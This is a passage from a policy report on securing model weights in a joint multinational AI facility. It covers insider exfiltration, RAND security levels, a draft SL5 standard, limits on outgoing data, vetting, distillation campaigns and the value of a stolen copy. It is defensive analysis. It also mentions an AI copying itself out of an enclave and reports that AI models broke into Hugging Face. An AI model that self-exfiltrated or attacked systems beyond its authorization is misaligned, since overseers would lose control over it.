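People who disagree about joint control often disagree on three questions. The first is whether a partner's staff could carry the weights out of a guarded building. If they couldn't, a single closed site would protect the model from everyone except its host. The second is how much a copy would help a partner, given the chips it controls and the models it could train or download anyway. If a copy adds little, even a leaky facility may be good enough. The third is whether limits on modification would hold once a partner has the weights, which matters for both Belfield's licences and MIRI's cap on further training.

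## Whether national staff could take the weights out

A foreign intelligence service that wants a company's model can bribe or blackmail an employee, or try to get its own candidate hired. A partner in a joint facility could get people inside more easily, because the treaty would probably entitle it to send engineers. It will want to do so because it is paying for a model it couldn't otherwise check, and some of those engineers will have to work close to the weights.

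### Staff who answer to different governments

An employee who takes the weights out of a joint facility may be acting on his government's orders, whereas one who takes secrets out of a national lab is a thief or a traitor. An engineer on loan from a defence ministry who copied the weights on its orders would breach the treaty but probably no law of his own country, and he could expect a promotion when he returned. He would also have training and equipment that a disgruntled employee would not have.

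The host country's courts may not deter a staff member from stealing the weights. The immunity that would let international staff refuse the host's improper orders would also protect a thief, unless his employer waived it.

Each partner would vet its own people, and the others would largely have to accept the result. They could run their own checks, but most records of a person's debts, family and past jobs are in the home country, and the government that sent an engineer is best placed to know whether that engineer works for an intelligence service.

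A mixed staff has one advantage over the staff of a national lab, who tend to trust each other. Engineers from rival states would watch each other closely and have good reason to report anything odd. This only helps if the rules put them where they can see what the others are doing.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for this kind of security. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and sorts 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories. Some are digital, such as running unauthorised code or misusing credentials. Others involve break-ins, suppliers or people. The category for people includes bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, and access that the organisation itself has approved, which a joint facility would grant routinely.

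RAND then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres; monitoring of every copy of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying harder; two independent layers of security |
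| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output; a ban on devices near the weights; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

SL3 covers ordinary insiders, but an engineer acting on a government's orders has both an employee's access and a state's resources. A joint facility would therefore need at least SL4, and SL5 if one of the partners is a leading cyber power that badly wants the weights.

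In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach. It would take new hardware and probably help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

### The draft standard for SL5

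The most detailed attempt at SL5 so far is the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026). Lisa Thiergart, who co-wrote the 2024 study on verifying AI agreements, leads the non-profit SL5 Task Force with Philip Reiner, and security engineers from frontier labs take part. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The assumed attack is equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

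The design puts one isolated network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the outside world. It contains the weight enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that reads them, including those for training, inference and fine-tuning. Each enclave is in a single building. Researchers elsewhere on the outer network can send requests in and get results back, but they have no direct access to the weights.

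Only approved code runs in an enclave. Engineers have to test every program and sign it cryptographically before it goes in, and nobody may write code interactively inside the enclave. The AI chips also reject unsigned code. A joint facility could build on this by requiring signatures from several partners, much as multiparty control would require several approvals to start a training run. Other governments would then have to approve any program an engineer wanted to run on the weights, but their reviewers would have to understand the code well enough to notice a problem.

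Staff enter through interlocking doors that admit only authorised people, and wireless devices are banned. Only employees with the highest level of vetting may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights.

A two-person rule works if the two people won't conspire. That is a reasonable assumption in a national lab, but in a joint facility two engineers from the same ministry might have the same orders, so the rota should always pair people from different partners. The Thor nuclear missiles that the United States supplied to Britain from 1958 to 1963 are a precedent, since they needed one key held by a British officer and another held by an American.

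Pairing by nationality makes the staff larger, though. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for weekends, leave and sickness. If each of nine partners wanted someone in the building at all times, the facility would need about 45 people, not counting researchers. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A joint facility could keep numbers down by letting partners take turns, but then some would have nobody there on a given night.

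### The cap on outgoing data

The draft's most distinctive measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit is meant to hold even if an attacker has defeated every other protection on the network without being noticed. At one megabit (10⁶ bits) per second, sending out one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days, compared with a little over two hours at one gigabit per second.

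Those figures assume that the thief can use the whole connection. If legitimate traffic fills nine-tenths of a one-megabit connection, copying the weights out would take two and a half years, by which time the model may well be out of date. A smaller model, with 100 billion weights at one byte each, would take nine days at the full megabit, so the limit has to depend on the size of the model.

Thiergart and colleagues say that limiting how much data can leave the facility protects the weights only if they are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the facility needs some other protection. They don't say how low the limit should be. RAND's experts had argued heatedly over the same idea. Some called it a very useful measure that hardly affects legitimate work, while others called it ineffective and very harmful to that work.

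Who is right depends largely on what the facility is for. Suppose each user receives 10,000 tokens of plain text a day, at four bytes per token, spread evenly over the day:

| Limit on outgoing data | Users it can serve | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 270,000 | 93 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 2.7 million | 9 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 27 million | 22 hours |
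| 1 gigabit per second | 270 million | 2.2 hours |

A research centre with a few thousand scientists would fit comfortably under the lowest limit. The draft's main example, a lab using AI to automate its own research, is similar. A facility that served the hospitals, schools and tax offices of nine countries from one enclave would need a connection fast enough to carry the weights out in an afternoon. The partners could compress the traffic, or discard the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only its final answers, as the draft suggests. They could also give the public a weaker model that runs outside the enclave, but that wouldn't satisfy a partner that joined the project for the best model.

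If the service were divided among ten enclaves, each could have a tenth of the connection's capacity. A thief at any one enclave would need ten times as long to take the weights out, but there would be ten copies of them to guard.

The limit is a bigger problem for training. Machines that train a model together must keep exchanging updates, which can be as large as the model itself. At one megabit per second, a single exchange for a trillion-weight model would take about three months. The draft allows several enclaves but forbids a direct network connection between them, so large transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say this rule may make training across several sites infeasible. They speculate that some kinds of training could work with one delivery of drives a day. They also doubt that any long-distance connection can be secured against a leading state,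 even behind two encryption devices from different suppliers.

This complicates plans like Forethought's, which spread the chips over several countries to protect partners from the host. If sites in different countries train one model together under the draft's rules, someone has to carry drives across borders, probably every day. The drives would be encrypted, and the partners could split the key between them, but there would still be many deliveries to guard. If the sites train separately, the partners lose much of the benefit of pooling their chips.

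### Vetting people from nine countries

The draft sorts jobs into five tiers according to how close they come to the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. People in the top two tiers and their references are also interviewed. The lowest tier is checked again every 18 months and the highest every 13. Restrictions increase with the tier and include reporting foreign contacts, giving notice of travel, and accepting limits on later employment.

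Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to resist the attackers they describe, and suggest governments may have to help. Gekker and colleagues likewise list vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the areas where companies need the state. A joint facility run by governments would be better placed to vet its staff. But the draft leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard, and they could make up most of a joint facility's staff.

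Existing practice under American export law is far from what a joint facility would need. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States already counts as an export to that person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, written after the Mythos order, describes how defence and chip companies handle this rule. They screen foreign employees for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' officials, and financial ties there, and they check the people with the most sensitive access most thoroughly. The article recommends that AI labs do the same instead of excluding foreigners, who make up much of their talent. By one estimate, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

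Staff screening looks for people with outside loyalties. Every engineer a partner sends would fail it, because continuing contact with a foreign government is part of the job. The checks could still find an engineer who was in debt or secretly working for a state outside the project. They couldn't establish whether the engineer's government would later tell him to copy the weights, since he may not know that himself when he is interviewed.

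A lab shared with China would also have a licensing problem if it were on American soil. According to Just Security, US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to receive technical data about weapons, and a lab can't always predict when a model's answer will contain such data. American labs would probably have to keep Chinese staff out of some tests of whether a model can help to build weapons. Those are among the tests that both sides of a joint lab would most want to see, so the founding treaty would need an exemption.

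### Fuchs and Khan

Both of the best-known thefts from multinational nuclear projects involved people whom a partner had vetted.

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic project in 1941, began passing secrets to the Soviet Union that year, and became a British citizen in 1942. MI5, the British security service, had received a report in 1934 that he was a communist, but largely discounted it because it came from a consulate of Nazi Germany. Fuchs went to the United States with a British team in December 1943 and reached Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945, before the first test, he gave his Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had read wartime Soviet cables.

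The Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that its scientists were reliable. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that letting Fuchs in was a mistake, but that he didn't see how he could have avoided it without insulting Britain by demanding control of its security checks. Partners in a joint AI facility would repeatedly risk insulting each other in the same way. They could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start that each partner may examine and reject the others' candidates, so that a refusal is not an insult.

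The case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies recounts in *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), is a closer parallel to a modern joint facility. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and founded Urenco to do it. In May 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm and subcontractor for Urenco's Dutch partner. The Dutch authorities cleared him only for work of limited sensitivity, but he was soon visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo. In late 1974 he spent 16 days at the plant translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge into Dutch for the project. By then he had offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme on them.

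Khan saw more than his clearance allowed, and nobody enforced its limits once he became useful. The designs he translated were German, but West Germany had played no part in hiring him. One careless subcontractor could therefore expose the secrets of the partners in the other two countries. Thiergart and colleagues would apply their vetting tiers to outside developers as well, which addresses this weakness if the partners enforce the vetting.

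The warnings didn't help much either. Frits Veerman, who worked with Khan at FDO, reported his suspicions about him, but his employers did little. Ruud Lubbers, who was the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the authorities had been ready to arrest Khan in 1975 but that the CIA had asked them to watch him instead. If Lubbers was right, an ally of the partners put learning about the spy ahead of protecting the designs.

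The Fuchs and Khan cases are poor guides to how hard it is to remove weights, because both men took know-how that they could memorise, copy by hand or carry in a bag of papers. A model's weights can run to a trillion numbers, too many for anyone to memorise. RAND draws a similar contrast between weights and a model's architecture, noting that the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise and that many more people need to know it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that some training methods can leak in a short conversation or from a glance at a screen.

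Fuchs spied for an outsider, and Khan approached an outside government himself. Neither was acting on orders from a partner in the project. The two cases show that a partner's vetting can miss a spy, but they don't show how often a partner would send one.

### The record so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light since.

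However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Nobody had to break in either time, because the companies had already given the weights to outsiders. The leaks are therefore stronger evidence against schemes that give each partner a copy than against a single guarded enclave.

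The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of security, because a state that had copied a frontier model would have no reason to announce it. Several of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state operations they knew of had never become public.

It is also hard to say how secure the labs are now. A speaker in *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published in May 2025, said that companies don't state their security levels publicly and that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to stopping criminal groups and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5, and on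 the present path AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches that level.

In the most relevant recent case, OpenAI staff found an audio recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, on 9 October, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The complaint alleges that security cameras showed him near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. A judge has ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors cited his resources and ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

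These are allegations, and the complaint doesn't say what he meant to do with the recordings or whether he was working for anyone. OpenAI said it had no indication that he took weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). If the allegations are true, he was trying to record executives' conversations, which fits RAND's view that know-how is easier to steal than weights. OpenAI found the device quickly, about two days after someone installed it, but a joint facility couldn't rely on the same clue, because a partner's representatives would have every right to be in the room.

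### How AI changes the odds

Breaking into a well-defended network takes rare skills, and AI models are acquiring some of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with simulated networks, where a model starts with a foothold and must carry out a full chain of attacks without human help. These networks lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-guarded real network, so a weight enclave would be a much harder target.

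The models are improving quickly, though. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and newer models have since outpaced both estimates. If the 4.7-month pace continued, the tasks would become more than a hundred times longer between the draft standard of March 2026 and the end of 2028, when the first SL5 facilities might open. That projection covers too long a period to be reliable, but a standard written for the attackers of 2026 will probably need rewriting before the first facilities built to it are finished.

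AI models that can help with hacking especially increase the risk from insiders. RAND could put disgruntled employees at security level 3 (SL3) because most of them lack the skills of a state's hackers, but an employee can now get some of those skills from a capable model. In a joint facility, it may also matter less which partner has the best intelligence service, since small partners could pay for access to models that provide much of the expertise.

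AI does less to weaken the physical measures. It can look for flaws in software and help to forge a credential, but it can't send more than one megabit per second through hardware built to carry only that much, assuming the hardware has no flaw. It also can't take the place of the second engineer in the room. As AI gets better at attacking software, the partners should rely more on physical measures and less on code. AI can also help the guards. OpenAI says it used its own models to work out where the hidden recorder came from and which employee planted it.

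The joint model could also be an insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues count an AI that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider, though their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI models, including one not yet released, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A model that could break into an outside company might also be able to attack the systems meant to contain it, though the incident doesn't show that a model would try to leave an enclave. The limit on outgoing data would slow a model as it slows an engineer, and approved-code rules would restrict what either could run.

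### A test

The partners could learn a good deal by staging thefts. They would put a worthless file the size of the weights into a finished enclave and protect it exactly as they would the model. Each partner would then pick a team from its own cleared staff, give it the full support of its intelligence service, and have it try to get the file out during normal work. The guards would know that attempts were coming, but not when or by whom. Neutral judges would record whether the file got out, whether anyone noticed, and how long it took them to notice.

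RAND's measures for SL4 include staged attempts to remove weights. The draft standard also calls for regular tests of this kind but lets the organisation decide how often to run them. Neither describes a test in which the facility's own partners act as the attackers.

Confidence in the result would require many attempts. If two teams from each of nine partners tried and all 18 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 failures in a row, assuming the attempts are independent and the teams are doing their best.

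Intelligence services testing the enclave may not use their best methods. Using one would reveal it to eight other governments, so a service has good reason to save it for a real theft. Even from a long run of failed attempts, the partners would learn only that the enclave had resisted the methods their rivals were willing to show them. They would learn more if a single team got the file out unnoticed, because they would then know that the enclave couldn't be trusted as it stood.

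The test would still be worth running because it would also measure how often the guards notice a removal, and the size of the penalty needed to deter one depends on that rate. The partners should run it before training begins, while the enclave contains nothing worth stealing.

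## What a partner gains from a copy, and what it can gain without one

Guarding the weights is worthwhile only if a partner would gain noticeably more by taking them than by other means, such as training its own model on the joint model's answers or waiting for someone to publish an equally good model.

### What the file contains and what it lacks

Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) describes weights as the property that frontier AI companies most need to protect. Someone who steals them gets the model's abilities without needing the world-class team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

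A partner in a joint facility would gain less from a copy of the weights than an outside thief would, because it can already query the model. A private copy would let the partner query the model without quotas, filters or logs, and continue to do so after being expelled. The partner could also alter the model, or use it for AI research without telling anyone the aim of that research.

The file doesn't show how to make the next model. Toner divides the ingredients of a model into algorithms, data and hardware, and a thief who takes only the weights gets none of them directly. The file and the code that runs it reveal the structure of the network. But the thief doesn't get the training data, the order of the training steps, the record of what the engineers tried and abandoned, or the engineers themselves. A partner can use the copy to generate training data for a successor, but it would still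 have to train that successor on its own chips.

### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to about sixteen H100s unmonitored. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so sixteen perform 8 × 10¹⁵. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about as large as any known when the draft appeared, would take them 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or roughly 1,980 years. Lower-precision arithmetic could halve that to about 990 years, which is still too long to be practical.

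They can run a finished model. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen have 1.28 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills one terabyte and leaves 0.28 terabytes for the text it is working on. Some current models are too big. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to Forkast (2026), so it would need 35 of these chips at one byte per weight. However, the draft limits computing power, not memory, and the H200, a later version of the same chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory but is no faster at arithmetic. Sixteen H200s could hold Kimi K3 if the owner compressed it to half a byte per weight, which usually reduces a model's quality somewhat.

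Sixteen H100s running a trillion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token could handle at most about 4,000 tokens per second, or 345 million a day, assuming two operations per weight. Real systems often fall well short of this. A model that used only a twentieth of its weights for each token could in principle handle up to twenty times as many tokens.

AISI gives a model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. At that rate, the sixteen chips could support about three attempts a day. They could not run a country's public services, but they would be plenty for a small hacking unit. A limit strict enough to prevent training would reduce the volume of this kind of use but still allow it. A partner could get round the reduction by opening more sites, because running separate copies of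 a model, unlike training, doesn't require fast links between them.

### What thousands of chips add

The table makes the same assumptions, namely a trillion-weight model that uses every weight and chips running at half speed:

| H100s | Tokens per second, at most | AI agents working at once, at 50 tokens per second each | Time for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,000 | 80 | 1,980 years |
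| 1,000 | 250,000 | 5,000 | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 2.5 million | 50,000 | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 25 million | 500,000 | 116 days |

A partner with 10,000 chips would struggle to train a rival to the joint model from scratch, but if it stole that model, it could run 50,000 copies to look for ways to train with less compute. These copies would be worth much less than 50,000 human researchers, because testing their ideas also takes chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that AI labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments. If the partner used half its chips to run copies and half for experiments, it would have 5,000 chips to test the ideas of 25,000 copies, or one chip for every five copies.

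In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that running more AI researchers than one's competitors gave a perhaps noticeable but not decisive advantage, and expected this to change within a few years. If it does, a private copy of the weights will become far more valuable to the United States and China than to partners with few chips. The two countries would then have the strongest motive to take a copy, although they are also the best able to manage without one.

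### How quickly a copy ages

A stolen model stops being an advantage once anyone can download an equally good one. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones, whose weights are public, therefore roughly indicates how long the advantage lasts.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the most careful estimate of the gap in hacking skills between open and closed models. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. It did about as well as closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and about as well as one released nearly seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper to run, with a full-length attempt on a network costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared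 with $85 for the closed models it matched. A partner would have little reason to risk expulsion for a copy of a model seven months old.

Other measurements give different gaps, partly because they cover different skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind across five fields, whereas AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks. Mozilla estimates a gap of about four months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

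*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the smallest gap, measured on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open model had beaten it, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

All of these figures measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that this is a different question from when the follower will reach the leaders' present level, which is what a thief cares about. The answers are the same if both sides improve steadily, but not if the leaders have just made a large jump. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made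 in April 2026. The figures also count from the day a company released its model. A partner could copy the joint model on the day training ended, and would also gain whatever time the facility then spent on testing.

The gap is also short because many developers are free to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If a joint facility paused while an effective ban prevented frontier training elsewhere, nobody would catch up. Suppose a copy is useful until open models match it, normally after six months. If everyone else stopped for a year just after the theft, the copy would stay useful for 18 months. Even if the facility didn't pause, the ban would make the stolen copy more valuable, because there might be no new open models near the frontier.

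### Learning from the model's answers

A partner can also gain much without access to the weights file. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In the original version, from 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. Today the developer usually sends the teacher many questions and trains the student on the text of its answers. Companies routinely distill their own models. According to Toner, Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way.

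American companies object when competitors do it to them. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them:

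| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | more than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | more than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | more than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | more than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | more than 400,000 |

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba carried out 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the table's, so the two figures shouldn't be added. Of the other two labs, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access, apparently to collect such transcripts.

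These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and the company has a commercial interest. They are also a poor measure of how much skill the labs acquired, because some exchanges served the labs' own customers or checked data quality, and the labs also used Claude for ordinary engineering. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the effect of the campaigns disclosed in February as very mixed.

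### How much distillation achieves

American officials and analysts disagree about how much the Chinese labs owe to distillation. Toner told the Senate in April that it was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI took the opposite view in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which describes distillation as the core of six firms' development strategy. The advisory is careless in places. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after that period.

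The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than three weeks in total, because Anthropic had switched it off from 12 June to 1 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot must have added the data very late in training. That would fit *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra. It says that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and learns from its successes.

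Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computation needed to get close to the frontier several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and says the evidence is patchy. Some of that evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller open models on answers from R1. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the smaller model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Models trained this way may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere.

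If distillation cut the computation fivefold, a partner with 10,000 H100s would need under eight months, instead of 3.2 years, to get near a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. With a stolen copy, it could use the model within a day. Distillation is also possible on a very small scale. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens of answers are enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-weight model on that many tokens takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ operations, which sixteen H100s could do in a little over a day. The result would be far from a frontier model, but inspectors would be unlikely to notice its training.

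Among models that allegedly learned from a rival, Kimi K3 has the best-documented capabilities. At its release, it was 95 days behind the best closed model on Raschka's index, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described it as near the frontier at 40% lower cost. It did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether it could exploit 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The best American models, tested with their outer safeguards off, gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

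The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests an explanation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so the answers Moonshot collected would have contained few examples of that skill. If so, restricting what a teacher model will answer also limits what a student model can learn from it. Anthropic's September report gives this some support. It describes a campaign in which Zhipu tried to get hacking skills out of Fable 5, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to models it thought were less protected.

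But nobody has tested the explanation directly, and Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking. Anthropic also says its research found that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the exchanges contain little about them, because general reasoning carries over. Chinese models aren't always weak in this field, either. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that secretly distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) argued that this was no longer always true and gave the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

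### A partner doesn't need fake accounts

AI companies defend against distillation mainly by identifying who is behind an account and closing it. Uren doubts that this will do much against a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to American models at 70% to 90% below the official price. The surest defence so far has been to keep a model from the public. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts on its restricted Mythos 5 model.

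A joint facility would find both defences hard to use, because its partners are entitled to query the best model and closing their accounts would break the agreement. The proposed limit on data leaving a weight enclave wouldn't help much either. At one megabit per second, the weights would take 93 days to get out, but four billion tokens of answers, at four bytes each, would take about a day and a half. If nine partners shared the connection equally, each would collect four billion tokens in about two weeks of ordinary use. At that rate, a partner would need eleven months to collect a hundred billion tokens, which is about as much as Epoch AI estimates MiniMax may have obtained from Claude.

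The facility could still make distillation less rewarding. Anthropic now shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. A joint facility could do the same. It could also search its logs for questions that seem designed to produce training data, but this would mean reading queries that the partners may have good reasons to keep private.

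It might be easier to allow distillation on agreed terms. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that American companies sell distillation rights to American developers of open models. A joint facility's treaty could include such a right, with a cap on volume and a ban on the most dangerous subjects. A partner would then have a lawful way to build a model it controlled completely, and so less reason to steal the original. The other partners would have to accept that this partner might remove every safeguard from its model.

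### What staff carry home

Partners' engineers will also take home what they learn about training when their postings end. Toner says that researchers who change jobs often carry such secrets between companies and countries. A partner in a joint facility would gain this knowledge without anyone having to change jobs.

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a lab's methods. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the models that reason at length before answering, several other labs had their own reasoning models within months. Knowing that something works helps a great deal. People who took part in the training would also know which attempts failed, and could avoid repeating them.

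Know-how goes out of date more slowly than a model because a good training method can serve for several generations, but it is of little use without chips. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, although they can learn from what the leaders do. Know-how would therefore be most useful to partners with large clusters of their own, while a partner with a few hundred chips would gain more from a copy of the weights.

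Hausenloy and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that staff know only their own part. This would limit the loss of know-how, but an engineer who sees only one part can't check what is going into the model. Some loss is probably unavoidable if partners are to have any real insight into the training.

### What the guard still protects

| Route | What the partner gets | What else it needs | What stands in its way |
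|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The whole model at once | Chips to run it | Security around the file |
| Distillation | Part of the model's skill, in a model of its own | A base model, chips for training, and time | Limits on queries, and filters |
| Staff know-how | Methods for training later models | Many chips, data and time | Division of work among staff |
| Waiting for an open model | Roughly the same abilities, some months later | Chips to run it | An effective ban on frontier training elsewhere |

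If anyone may train models, guarding the weights denies a partner perhaps two to eight months of private use. That is a modest benefit for a facility built to resist the best intelligence services, although a few months' head start in finding software flaws could matter a great deal in a crisis. Guarding is worth more if the model has dangerous skills that the facility filters out of its answers, because a thief gets those skills at once, while a partner that distils the model may get only some of them. It is worth most during a long pause with an effective ban on outside training, because no new open model or quickly trained rival would make the stolen copy obsolete.

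Know-how and distillation weaken the case for guarding the file mainly when a partner has many chips. The United States or China could use either to help train its own model within months, if the agreement allowed it to train at all. A small partner would probably gain much more from the file, but it would also do less with it unless it passed the file on.

Better measurements could replace much of this guesswork. The facility could give a test team one partner's normal access, an open base model and a fixed number of chips, and see how close the team could get to the joint model in six months. Repeating the test with and without filters would show whether the filters keep a student model from learning dangerous skills, which the comparison of Kimi K3 with American models can't establish. To measure how much a copy would help with research, the facility could give two similar teams the same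 AI training problem and equal numbers of chips, with one team using the joint model and the other using the best open model. If the team with the joint model finished in half the time, a theft would be far more serious than the gap in test scores suggests.

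## Whether limits on fine-tuning can follow the model

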